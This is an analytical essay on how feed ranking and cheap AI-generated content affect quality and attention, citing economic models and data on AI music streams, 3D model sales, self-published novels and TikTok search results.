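Ranking posts by what researchers consider good content doesn't necessarily please users either. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in which 9,386 people used a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Five new rankings promoted content that researchers considered constructive, such as posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. Political hostility fell slightly, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Because the researchers chose which values to promote, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each user's own values shaped the feed.

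Platforms may also have little short-term reason to care whether people think their time was well spent, since someone can consider a video a waste of time and still return the next day. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tried to predict whether users of a large social media platform would return the next day. Predictions based on users' behaviour and background were right 78% of the time. Adding users' answers about whether a video had been worth their time left the accuracy at 78%, while adding their answers about whether they were likely to return for similar posts raised it to 83%. Each answer concerned a single video, and the predictions covered only the next day, so a long run of worthless videos might still drive people away.

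### Popularity and luck

A feed's predictions depend partly on how other people have reacted to a post, so popularity can lead to more popularity. In the classic demonstration, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs on the Music Lab website and download the ones they liked.

Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. If popularity depended only on how good the songs were, the same songs should have become hits in every world.

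The same songs did not succeed in every world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. In all eight worlds, successful songs were also further ahead of the rest than they were among people who couldn't see the counts. In a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity, as a chart or a ranked feed does, success became even harder to predict and the gap grew wider. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results with a very different set of participants.

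The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who couldn't see how often others had downloaded it, which is closer to appeal than to quality in a critic's sense. Popularity was therefore an unreliable guide even to what this same audience liked when choosing independently, and it is presumably no better a guide to artistic merit.

In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), misleading information about which songs were popular weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. More recently, in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026), American participants chose articles from a list designed to resemble a social media feed, with randomly assigned numbers of likes and shares. The likes clearly affected which articles people picked.

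Early luck doesn't specifically favour bad work, and the worst songs in Music Lab mostly stayed at the bottom. But it makes a huge view count weak evidence that viewers preferred a clip to others they might have seen. The video of rabbits on a trampoline, for example, may have spread partly because it happened to do well in its first hour. This kind of luck also helps anyone who can easily post hundreds of clips, since each one is another chance to get an early lead.

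### The case for engagement

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that behaviour reveals a lot about what people value. At Kuaishou, people who said they were satisfied with a video had engaged with it more than they usually did, and dissatisfied people had engaged less. Kuaishou asked only people who had watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so the comparison leaves out anyone who swiped away at once. Including them would probably strengthen the link between engagement and satisfaction, because leaving immediately is a fairly clear sign of dislike.

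Meta's results also support this. Its model for predicting survey answers uses the main system's engagement predictions as inputs, and it correctly predicted whether a video matched a user's interests 71.5% of the time. A platform that has some survey answers to learn from can therefore predict much of what people would say about a video from what they and others do.

Ranking by behaviour can also be much better than the alternatives. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings benefited consumers substantially more than a list of bestsellers did. But people usually think more about buying something than about letting the next video play, so purchases may reveal preferences more reliably than viewing time does.

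Stated preferences can also be inaccurate, because people may describe the person they would like to be or forget things they enjoy. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news interests that 698 people had listed with what they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was on their list, compared with 55% to 62% expected by chance. But of all the categories that were either on a person's list or among their most-clicked, only about 23% on average were in both.

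The choices people make on reflection aren't always admirable either. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's tweets by what that user said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It was about as likely as Twitter's ranking to contain attacks on those opponents.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that only the reflective self's satisfaction counts. Someone who thinks watching silly videos is a good way to spend an hour could reject that assumption, and data on viewing could not prove them wrong.

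The charge of wishful thinking is less convincing when people judge something they have already watched. Someone who says a video they just saw wasn't worth the time is reporting an experience, even if a little embarrassment affects the answer. Khambatta's participants likewise felt better off after getting recommendations based on their ideals.

Some behaviour also reflects deliberate choice, such as adding the break reminders that several platforms offer to a feed. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more users add these reminders as a platform pushes engagement up, the platform can infer that the extra viewing is making its users worse off.

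## What happens to quality when content costs almost nothing to make?

Good work can survive among large amounts of cheap content if enough viewers find it worth looking for. If they don't, creators lose their reason to make it, even though nobody's taste has changed. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, work out mathematically when each outcome occurs.

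### Creators, viewers and search costs

In the model, each creator posts one item per period, such as a video, and chooses between high and low effort. High effort produces a better video but costs more. Creators earn the same amount per view, whatever the quality.

Each viewer has time for only some of the videos and chooses to be selective or passive. Selective viewers make the effort to search, watch the good videos first and fill any remaining time with poor ones. Passive viewers watch a random sample. People copy whoever is doing better, so more successful strategies spread and the others die out. Selectivity in this model is the share of viewers who search.

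Chujyo and colleagues give numerical examples, including these two:

| Symbol | Meaning | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | Number of creators, each posting one video | 20 | 20 |
| *n* | Number of viewers | 100 | 100 |
| σ | Share of the videos that each viewer watches | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $b_H - b_L$ | Extra benefit to a viewer from a good video compared with a poor one | 1 | 3 |
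| $c_A$ | Cost to a viewer of searching | 10 | 2 |
| $c_H$ | Extra cost to a creator of high effort | 2 | 2 |
| *r* | Payment to a creator per view | 1 | 1 |

What a viewer gains by searching depends on how common good videos are. If there are none, searching finds nothing, and if every video is good, a random sample is just as good. Searching helps most when there are exactly enough good videos to fill a selective viewer's time, which is *m*σ of them. A selective viewer then watches *m*σ good videos, while a passive viewer's random sample contains only *m*σ × σ. The difference is *m*σ(1 − σ) videos, each worth an extra $b_H - b_L$. If even this best case is worth less than the cost of searching, selectivity never pays:

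$$m\sigma(1-\sigma)(b_H - b_L) < c_A$$

In the first example, each viewer watches 10 of the 20 videos. If 10 of the 20 are good, a selective viewer sees all 10 and a passive viewer sees about 5. The five extra good videos add 5 to a selective viewer's payoff, but the effort of searching subtracts 10, so viewers stop searching. Good videos then get no more views than poor ones, and creators stop making the extra effort. Eventually there are no selective viewers and no good videos, which Chujyo and colleagues call collapse.

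Paying creators more per view wouldn't prevent this, because *r* doesn't appear in the condition. A higher rate rewards poor videos just as much as good ones.

### How a few selective viewers can sustain quality

In the second example, searching can bring a benefit of up to 15 and costs only 2. The model can then settle with about 93% of creators making good videos, although only 3.7% of viewers search for them.

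So few selective viewers are enough because only they affect the choice between high and low effort. The 100 viewers watch 10 videos each, so the average video gets 50 views. Passive viewers spread their views evenly over good and poor videos, which gives nobody a reason to work harder. Selective viewers watch only good videos, which gives each good video two extra views. At a payment of 1 per view, those views exactly cover the extra cost of high effort, which is 2.

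Passive viewers benefit from other people's searching, since 93% of what they watch is good. This also keeps selectivity from spreading, because passive viewers would be no better off if they searched too. Out of 10 videos, a selective viewer sees 10 good ones and a passive viewer sees about 9.3. The difference is worth 2, which only offsets the effort of searching.

The 3.7% depends heavily on how cheap good work is in this example, where the extra effort costs only 4% of what an average video earns. If effort cost 20 instead of 2, each good video would need 20 extra views from selective viewers, and about 37% of viewers would have to be selective. The share of good videos would stay at 93%, because it depends on when viewers stop finding it worthwhile to search. For the same reason, making good work cheaper wouldn't increase its share in this model, but would reduce the number of selective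 viewers needed to support it.

### Why a collapsed platform may stay collapsed

Collapse remains stable even with the second set of numbers. Once there are no good videos and no selective viewers, a creator who makes a good video spends 2 on it and gets no extra views. A viewer who searches also spends 2 and finds nothing, so both would do better by doing what everyone else is doing.

A few creators can't easily rescue the platform either. If one of the 20 makes good videos, a selective viewer always sees that creator's video and a passive viewer sees it half the time. The gain from searching is half of 3, or 1.5, which still doesn't justify the effort. With two such creators, the gain is 3, so searching is worthwhile, but making good videos is worthwhile for those creators only if nearly 4% of viewers search. Recovery therefore requires creators and viewers to change at roughly the same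 time.

In the model, quality can also decline slowly and then suddenly. At a search cost of 2, searching is worthwhile whenever good videos make up between 7% and 93% of the total, and a healthy platform settles at the top of that range. At a search cost of 8 the range is 27% to 73%, and at 14 it is 47% to 53%. Above 15, searching is never worthwhile. So as the search cost rises, the share of good videos falls gradually to about half and then drops to zero. If the search cost later returned to 2, the platform could stay collapsed, because there would be no good videos left to find.

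### What cheap AI changes

Low-effort videos already cost nothing to make in this model, so AI can't make them any cheaper. Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI instead raises the search cost, because viewers have more material to look through.

The number of videos would also grow. In the formula, a larger *m* makes collapse less likely, but only because it assumes each viewer watches a fixed share of all videos. If the number of videos rose from 20 to 200, each viewer would watch 100 instead of 10. If viewers still had time for only 10, the average video would get 5 views instead of 50, while good work would cost as much as before. With the other numbers from the second example, keeping 93% of videos good would then require about 37% of viewers to be selective. Even this assumes that searching through 200 videos is no harder than searching through 20.

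AI might also make low-effort videos better. In the second example, selectivity disappears if the difference in value between good and poor videos falls below 0.4. But viewers would lose little, because the poor videos would be nearly as good.

Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu study how AI's effects change as it improves. Their paper, which Zou's *Publications* lists as *Welfare Implications of Democratization in Content Creation*, is forthcoming or already out in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. According to the University of Florida's *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators*, they model a market where AI lets novices compete with professionals, and they vary the AI's quality from poor to expert. In the model, consumers can't always tell who made what, and a large volume of content congests the recommendation system.

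Middling AI content harms both consumers and professionals in this market because it makes good work harder to find. Much better AI can help both groups, because consumers get better content from novices and professionals can use AI to improve work that is already good.

Zou and colleagues recommend that platforms label AI content so that consumers can find professionals' work more directly. This should work as long as professionals make the good content and AI makes the bad. But the researchers also advise professionals to use AI, and once they do, a label no longer separates good work from bad. The label may also lead audiences to rate professionals' work lower because it discloses that they used AI.

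### Too much of the same thing

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) describes a different problem, which can arise even if AI work is as good as human work. In its model, all content is equally good, but people want different things. For example, among viewers who want a picture of a dog playing with a tennis ball, some want a particular breed and others a particular background.

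Creators can make the kind of picture they personally like, at a cost, or post whatever the AI generates for free. The more pictures of one kind there are relative to the number of people who want them, the less each picture earns.

Under Chaimanowong's "AI-slop" lemma (a minor theorem), a platform can't settle on the mix of pictures people want if the AI produces a different mix. If it did, every picture would earn the same amount, so creators could switch to AI, earn just as much and save the cost of making pictures themselves. They would all switch, and the platform would end up with the AI's mix.

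In a simple version of the model, half of the viewers want one kind of picture and half want another, and a handmade picture costs as much to make as it would earn if supply matched demand. Some creators keep working by hand only if less than about 14% of the AI's output is the kind it underproduces. At 20%, all creators use AI. Chaimanowong's revenue formula then gives 37% fewer likes from viewers who want the underproduced kind and 26% more from the others. Total likes fall by only 5%, so a platform that tracks overall engagement might barely notice that it serves half of its audience poorly.

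Chaimanowong proposes that the platform pay a bonus for any picture that earns more than a set amount. Pictures that people want but few creators supply earn the most, so the bonus encourages creators to make those by hand, and the platform doesn't need an AI detector. The bonus can bring the mix of pictures closer to what people want, though some AI content always remains. It rewards unmet demand rather than artistic merit, so the platform would also pay for more sentimental puppy pictures if they were in short supply.

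The right way to reward creators may also change if AI learns from their work. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) models creators whose effort also improves what their rivals can make with AI. Some creators may then do less and rely on the others, who may also do less because their effort helps the competition. Giving all the attention to the best work, or dividing it in proportion to quality, may produce no stable outcome. Ohayon and colleagues suggest fixing in advance how much each creator receives per unit of quality, regardless of the quality of others' work.

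### How slop producers work

Jiaru Tang, Xiaoting Yu, Patrik Wikström and Kylie Pappalardo studied people who make slop in China between 2023 and 2025. These creators usually hide their identities and working arrangements, but some gave the researchers access. *Behind "AI slop"* (2026), a summary published by Australia's ADM+S research centre, reports that a typical creator could produce more than 50 videos a week. Some said they earned between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month.

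The creators turn content that has already gone viral into a formula. They test variations and mass-produce the ones that work, often across several accounts. One successful format shows pets doing a motorcycle dance.

Tang and Wikström (2024), in *'Side job, self-employed, high-paid'*, describe an earlier stage of the same business. They interviewed Xiaonan, an entrepreneur who ran six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each and reported earning over US$5,500 from TikTok in one month. He had also started selling tutorials, so he had a reason to make the work look profitable. Other creators took popular clips from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, added AI dubbing and posted them abroad. Many drew hundreds of thousands of views despite clumsy voices and error-filled subtitles.

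Suppose a clip has a 1% chance of going viral. Someone who posts 50 in a week has about a 40% chance of at least one hit, and can then make 50 more like it. Jason Koebler of 404 Media told NPR (2025) that slop makers are trying "to basically win the algorithmic lottery". The lottery comparison fits the first hit, but a producer who has found a winning format no longer depends entirely on luck. Creators in Chujyo and colleagues' model can't work this way, because each posts one video per period and never learns from the result.

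Each clip takes little work, but the producer puts considerable skill into testing what the feed rewards. Tang says that creativity "doesn't disappear" but moves into testing and optimising. Slop can therefore become more engaging while still costing almost nothing per clip. Testing can also make it better if viewers engage more with better clips, but people often keep watching things they don't value.

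This research is good evidence of how producers work, but it doesn't show how well the typical producer does, because people who tried making slop, earned nothing and gave up are harder to find than people with six successful accounts.

### Do real markets fit the models?

Chujyo and colleagues keep the number of creators fixed, but real creators join and leave platforms. In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Fu (2026) studied two Chinese visual art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator. On Graffiti Kingdom, activity rose after the platform banned AI art, at least in the short term. The results suggest that creators respond to a platform's attitude to AI, although a change in activity doesn't necessarily mean a change in quality.

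*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models a market in which creators can use AI, work by hand or leave. Viewers differ in how much they care about quality, and AI work can't rise above a certain level. Work slightly better than AI's best costs much more to make but doesn't earn much more, so nobody makes it. The modeled market splits into cheap AI work and expensive human work, and middling human work disappears.

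Viewers may be better or worse off overall, depending on how much the extra AI content gets in their way. If it bothers them enough, even those who want the best human work may leave the market. Zhang and Zhang also simulate how such a market develops over time, but they chose settings under which some human creators would survive and others wouldn't, so the simulation can't be used to predict that human work will survive.

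Readers can benefit from more books even when average quality falls. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that language models tripled the number of new books released between 2022 and 2025. Average quality, measured by how much people used the books, fell, but the number of books of modest quality rose. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books increased consumer surplus (the benefit to readers beyond what they pay) by 7% in 2025.

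Readers can gain while the average quality of books falls because they don't pick books at random. A thousand unreadable books do little harm to someone who never comes across them. Passive viewers in Chujyo and colleagues' model watch a random sample, so a similar fall in average quality would hurt them.

Studies of other platforms suggest similar gains. Lam (2025) and a colleague at Stanford found that AI products crowded out other work in a marketplace for creative goods, but that new AI firms increased the quality and variety of goods on sale. *The AI Democratization Paradox* found that machine translation greatly increased the amount of content across more than 100 language editions of Wikipedia without reducing its quality or readership. Wikipedia doesn't pay by the view, however, and its volunteers can correct or delete poor work, so a social media feed may fare worse.

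Real feeds rank videos rather than showing a random sample. If the ranking favours good videos, passive viewers can see them without searching, even when most new content is poor. If it favours whatever keeps people watching, passive viewers may see more slop than they would by chance. The ranking may therefore matter more than the proportion of slop among new uploads.

A single scale of quality is also a large simplification. Every viewer in Chujyo and colleagues' model agrees on which videos are good, but the general readers in the prose experiment hardly agreed at all about which passages were better. If selective viewers look for different things, they spread their views over more creators, and each creator gains less from extra effort. Chaimanowong leaves quality out altogether. A real feed can have too many puppy videos, and most of them can also be bad.

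### Giving up the search is not losing taste

In Chujyo and colleagues' model, the benefits viewers get from good and poor videos are fixed. After the collapse in the first example, every viewer would still get more from a good video than from a poor one. Viewers stop searching because it is no longer worth the effort, much as someone might stop visiting second-hand bookshops after the good ones close. They tolerate the poor videos, but their taste has not changed.

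The model therefore doesn't show that exposure to slop lowers taste, because it assumes exposure has no such effect. It also leaves out viewers who enjoy slop for its own sake. Chujyo and colleagues suggest that later versions could include the satisfaction people get from low-quality content such as sensationalism.

In a platform's records, a loss of taste would look much the same as a higher search cost. Suppose that viewers in the second example came to value a good video only 0.3 more than a poor one, instead of 3. Searching would then gain them at most 1.5, less than the search cost of 2, so they would stop being selective. They would also stop if their taste stayed the same and the search cost rose to 16. In both cases, the records would show people passively watching whatever came next.

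People may watch poor videos because their taste has declined or because they have given up searching for better ones. When a good video and a poor one are equally easy to get, people who have only given up searching should pick the good one as often as before, while people whose taste has declined should pick it less often.

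## Do listeners and buyers choose machine-made music, images and books?

AI-generated work makes up a large share of new music, 3D models and books, but a much smaller share of listening and spending. Some people reject AI work when they find it, but many never come across it, and most available figures don't separate these two groups. A few AI songs and books have found large audiences.

### Uploads and plays on Deezer

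The streaming service Deezer publishes the best-known figures on AI music, because it runs its own AI detector on incoming tracks. Its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reported in April that Deezer received almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from 10,000 in January 2025. These tracks made up about 44% of uploads but only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer classed 85% of the 2025 streams of AI-generated tracks as fraudulent.

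Fraudsters typically upload songs and have bots play them. As the law firm Venable (2026) explains, streaming services pool royalties and share them out according to use, so fake plays take money from other artists. AI presumably helps because fraudsters can cheaply make thousands of songs and spread the fake plays thinly across them. Across Deezer's whole catalogue, only 8% of streams in 2025 were fraudulent, according to the company's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

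If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, the genuine share is

$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.85) = 0.003$$

or 0.3% of all streams. Using Deezer's full range of 1% to 3% gives between 0.15% and 0.45%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Deezer sometimes describes the fraud as "up to" 85%.

AI uploads then rose to about 90,000 a day and passed half of all uploads at their peak in June. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, still put AI's share of streams at 1% to 3% in October. The extra uploads had no obvious effect on listening, although AI's share of streams could have doubled and stayed within that range.

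Deezer's figure of 1% to 3% of streams covers millions of AI tracks and consists mostly of fake plays, so it doesn't indicate the kind of popularity that a single artist with real fans has. Taylor Swift set a record in 2023 with 1.7% of all streams, according to the music blogger dadadrummer in *A Modest Proposal*.

### Why the gap isn't a measure of taste

The gap between 44% of uploads and 0.3% of genuine listening does not show that listeners reject machine-made music almost entirely, because the first figure covers only new tracks and the second covers listening to everything ever released. Any new song, whether made by a person or a machine, has to compete with all earlier music.

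Most human-made songs also go almost unheard. In *The AI Music Streaming Flood*, Ingham (2026) reports that streaming services held 253 million tracks at the end of 2025. About 88% of them had fewer than 1,000 plays that year, and 55.3 million had none. He writes that streaming services were already full of unheard tracks before AI music arrived. He also calculates that human uploads to Deezer have held steady at 90,000 to 95,000 a day, so AI tracks have added to human uploads rather than replacing them.

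Deezer also makes AI music hard to find. Between January 2025 and August 2026, it excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists. Deezer says this is why AI's share of listening is so low.

According to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer took AI songs off its playlists partly to see how many people would still play them, and so whether AI music was becoming a niche genre or catching on with young people. Few people played the songs after that. This is good evidence that not many people look for AI music, but it doesn't show what they would do if an AI song came on next.

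Deezer reported that more than 53,000 people moved to it from competing services in October 2026, and that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey published with this figure, 74% of people who use streaming services thought their playlists contained none. The survey covered different people, so we can't calculate how many were wrong, but many listeners evidently have AI songs without knowing it. One track among hundreds is weak evidence of enjoyment, and some of the tracks may have come from playlists that other people compiled. Still, the findings suggest that people don't reliably reject AI music when a service allows it.

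### A closer comparison on Spotify

Spotify is a better place to compare AI and human music because it doesn't exclude AI tracks from recommendations, but it doesn't label them publicly. Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, therefore used Deezer's labels. A leaked dataset covering nearly every track on Spotify included 53 million released since January 2024. The researchers found about 41 million of these on Deezer and copied its label for each.

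AI tracks rose from less than 1% of Spotify's weekly releases in January 2024 to more than 40% by November 2025, when they made up 5.1% of the catalogue. But Wu and colleagues estimate from play counts that AI tracks earned only about 0.3% of royalties between January and May 2026.

The team also compared how individual tracks and artists did:

| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays since release | 93% | 64% |
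| Tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays, January to May 2026 | 92.7% | 67.5% |
| Tracks with at least 100,000 plays, January to May 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Rise in typical daily plays for songs released after an artist's first big hit | 5 times | 16 times |

Human songs did much better than machine-made ones, although about two-thirds of the human songs also flopped. The labels cover only tracks released since 2024, so old favourites don't distort this comparison.

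The gap is smaller among modest successes. Wu and colleagues define a hit as a song with at least 6,000 plays a month, enough to earn roughly $200 a year. In the latest month they examined, AI artists released 8,475 hits, while human artists averaged about 72,000 a month in late 2025. AI music therefore made up more than 40% of new releases but roughly one in ten new hits. Some of those hits may have got their plays from bots, which the team couldn't filter out.

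The 2.7% of AI artists who released more than 30 tracks a month were making most new AI music by October 2025, but they made only 21% of the AI hits. If slop means work produced in bulk, listeners chose it much less often than they chose other AI music.

The last row of the table bears on whether listeners reject AI artists or just fail to discover them. AI artists gained much less from a big hit than human artists did, even though a hit makes people aware of the artist. However, the team defined a big hit as a song in the top 1% of its own category, and the top 1% of AI songs have far fewer plays than the top 1% of human songs. A smaller hit would bring fewer people back even if they liked it just as much.

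Spotify's recommendations also rarely lead from popular human songs to AI songs. Wu and colleagues simulated 500,000 listeners who each started with a popular human song and followed recommendations at random for 20 more tracks. Only 4.4% of these sessions included an AI song, but once one had played, the chance that the next would also be AI was 39%. Because Spotify tries to recommend what people will like, Wu and colleagues interpret the rarity of AI songs as a sign that listeners prefer human music. They may be right, but Spotify has little data on a song that nobody has heard, so AI songs could also have few listeners because they are rarely recommended.

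### Why producers keep uploading

Wu and colleagues estimate that an AI track costs about two cents to make and distribute, assuming someone fully uses a $100 annual music-generator subscription and pays a distributor $26 a year. They also estimate that AI tracks earned $13.4 million on Spotify in the first five months of 2026. Their figures imply about 8.5 million AI tracks, so the average track earned roughly $1.60.

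Hardly any track earned the average. About 93% earned nothing, three-quarters of the rest earned less than $10, and only 1,632 earned more than $1,000. Most of the mass producers made no money. But as with slop videos, one hit can pay for thousands of failures, so the number of uploads is a poor measure of how many people want them.

### How reliable are the labels?

Both sets of figures depend on Deezer's detector. Wu and colleagues tested an open-source version of it on 1,000 AI songs and 1,000 human ones, and it classified 99.6% of them correctly. They then made 20 new AI songs, altered each with a simple method such as compressing the file or adding reverb, and uploaded them to Deezer, which labelled none of them as AI.

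Deezer told the team that it had seen little evidence of people trying to fool the detector. Any AI songs that do fool it count as human in these figures. That would matter most if the producers who disguise their songs are also good at attracting listeners, because the figures would then miss some of the most popular AI songs.

Other checks on AI music are weak. Musicians can't upload directly to Spotify, so they go through companies called distributors. The researchers sent eight AI songs to each of 11 distributors, five of which said they didn't accept fully AI-generated music. Four of those five approved every song. In total, 73 of the 88 submissions got through, and the two distributors that rejected the rest didn't give AI as the reason. Listeners on most services therefore have little chance of knowing which songs are AI-generated, so they can't reject them on principle.

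### Is there a "slop ceiling"?

Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, take Deezer's figures as evidence that audiences are "simply refusing to play" AI music. They argue that this refusal puts a "slop ceiling" on how successful it can be, however much of it there is.

Woodbridge and O'Hare suggest four reasons for the ceiling. People may sense a difference they can't put into words. Discovering an AI act may bring a fan no status. Most slop expresses nothing, and listeners may notice. Finally, audiences may feel that artists have to earn attention through practice and struggle, which AI acts skip. They call these reasons a "working hypothesis" and are least confident about the last one.

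The main weakness of Woodbridge and O'Hare's argument is that they treat Deezer's figures as the result of listeners' choices, while Deezer attributes them to its decision to keep AI tracks out of recommendations. People can't reject songs they never encounter, so the figures don't show that listeners refuse AI music. The listening test in which 97% of participants failed to classify three songs correctly also counts against the idea that people sense a difference, although they might react to a difference without being able to name its source.

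A streaming service could test the idea directly by inserting AI and human songs at random into the same slot in people's recommendations, without labels, and comparing how often people skip or save them. If people skip the AI songs more, they like them less. If they skip both kinds equally, the present gap is probably due to how people discover songs. Repeating the test with labels would show how much people object to AI itself.

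Deezer may soon have some evidence on that last question. Wendel reports that by the end of 2026, Deezer will let users switch off AI music in their search results. Users who do so would be deliberately rejecting AI music, whereas users who don't play a song may just never have seen it.

### AI acts that found an audience

Some AI acts have attracted many listeners, often with help from playlists. In 2025 a supposed band, The Velvet Sundown, released two albums of generic psychedelic rock. Its songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist, and on other playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. The songs had millions of streams within weeks, according to GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025). Those streams may reflect tolerance more than preference, since a playlist keeps playing unless the listener skips a song or stops it.

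Charts that rely on purchases or radio play are less exposed to that problem. Woodbridge and O'Hare collect several examples:

- *Walk My Walk*, by the AI country act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025. It also had over 3 million Spotify streams in less than a month.
- *How Was I Supposed to Know?*, by the AI singer Xania Monet, reached number 30 on Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart in autumn 2025. It was the first AI-led song on any Billboard radio chart, and a record company reportedly signed the act for $3 million.
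- An AI-generated track displaced the singer Tyla at the top of Billboard's Afrobeats chart in May 2026.

These positions are less impressive than they sound. *Walk My Walk* needed only about 3,000 paid downloads to reach number one, so the chart is easy to manipulate, and press reports raised the possibility that somebody had done so. Radio programmers choose what to broadcast, so airplay shows what they expect listeners to accept.

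Woodbridge and O'Hare argue that none of these AI acts has become a star, which they see as further evidence of a ceiling. But very few human acts become stars either, and most of the AI acts had been known for less than a year. A fair test would compare them with human newcomers who had similar early success.

The acts also differ in how much people contributed. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes Xania Monet's lyrics and bases them on her own life. Monet's success shows that listeners can accept an AI voice, but it is little evidence that they accept low-quality music.

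### 3D models

Purchases show a similar gap. CGTrader is an online shop for 3D models, the digital objects used in games, films and architectural images. Between June 2025 and May 2026, AI-generated models made up 17.6% of its uploads but only 1.1% of its revenue, according to Fabbaloo's *CGTrader Report Reveals 3D Model Marketplace Trends, AI Performance*. CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) interprets this as buyers' judgment of AI-generated models.

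AI models accounted for 2.6% of sales, according to Fortune (2026), but only 1.1% of revenue. The average AI sale therefore brought in about 42% as much as the average sale overall (1.1 ÷ 2.6), so the revenue share understates how often people chose AI models.

The comparison with uploads also has the same flaw as Deezer's, since a year's new models compete with everything already in the shop. CGTrader says that supply grew by 18.5% over the year. If that refers to the number of models on sale, the year's uploads made up about 16% of the catalogue by the end, and the year's AI uploads made up about 2.7%, close to AI's 2.6% share of sales. CGTrader's phrase "buyers refusing to pay" therefore looks like an overstatement, although this rough calculation leaves out older AI models and any models that sellers removed.

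The company's survey gives better evidence that quality is a problem. Tangermann (2026), in *The Economy Has Spoken*, reports that 20% of buyers had tried AI and found it not good enough, and that only 4% of people who buy models for 3D printing said it works well. A flawed model may fail to print, so these buyers discover poor quality in a way that listeners don't. However, Mensley (2026), in *StAI Away*, reports that 72% had never tried an AI model, so most had not rejected one after trying it.

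CGTrader also has an interest in the result because it depends on human designers. It told them that the report was "a portrait of your work holding up under pressure". AI products crowded out other work in the marketplace that Lam studied, so the outcome isn't universal.

### Books

The strongest evidence that people will pay for AI work comes from novels. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examined 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon from 2023 to 2026. The researchers ran each novel's full text through an AI detector and matched the novel to its daily sales records. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text.

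Books with more than 25% AI text made up a large share of the catalogue and a smaller share of sales, as in music. But MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, reports that eight books with AI text, all linked to one top author, together earned $1.7 million in a year.

The number of books that sold in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so average revenue per selling book fell by about 54%. Books without AI text lost the most ground in genres where AI was common, especially where many books were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. AI books drawing readers away from human ones would produce this pattern, but genres that attract AI may also have become more crowded for other reasons.

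Human authors may lose income to AI books even if readers don't prefer them. If a thousand new romances each take a few sales, together they can reduce what other books earn, even if none of them is popular. Kindle Unlimited subscribers also risk little by trying an unfamiliar book.

Reimers and Waldfogel, whose larger study covers all kinds of books, found that AI has not displaced authors who were active before language models. The two results may be compatible, since self-published genre fiction is unusually easy to flood and established authors can keep selling while newcomers struggle. They also found that AI-assisted books got lower customer ratings than human-made ones but still sold modestly, according to FlowingData (2026). Some buyers were evidently less happy with these books, so sales alone don't show that readers were satisfied.

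These sales also don't show that readers would choose a book they knew AI had written. One reviewer quoted by MIT IDE objected to Amazon selling "AI slop without at least informing its customers".

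## Does machine-made content win attention in video and text feeds?

AI videos and posts fill a large share of some social media feeds, and a few AI channels have billions of views. There is much less evidence that AI content attracts more attention than human content shown to the same people. A very large study of LinkedIn posts found only a tiny advantage for AI posts. Two services that offered only AI video drew many curious users at first but seem to have kept few of them.

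People usually choose a book before they read it, but a feed supplies the next item automatically. The amount of AI-generated content in a feed therefore shows what people are exposed to, which depends on what creators upload and how the platform ranks it, as well as on what viewers like.

### How much AI content do feeds serve?

In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues at the research group AI Forensics used accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland to search TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags. The hashtags covered Trump, Zelensky, the pope, health and history, in English and local languages. The team studied search results because a feed depends heavily on what its user has already watched. Two people independently examined each of the top 30 results without seeing its label or hashtags, and disagreed about 4% of items.

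About a quarter of TikTok results contained AI imagery on both dates (183 of 720 on the first and 161 of 690 ten days later). Instagram's results contained only 13 different AI posts. The share varied greatly by subject. For one hashtag about the pope, more than half of the TikTok results in Poland contained AI imagery.

Some of these videos showed politicians as toddlers, some depicted waking up in a historical period, and others were fake street interviews. One AI-generated clip of an explosion had been reposted as real footage from Iran. But the count also included animations of processes inside the human body, which may be good videos. The count therefore measures how common AI imagery was, not how common slop was.

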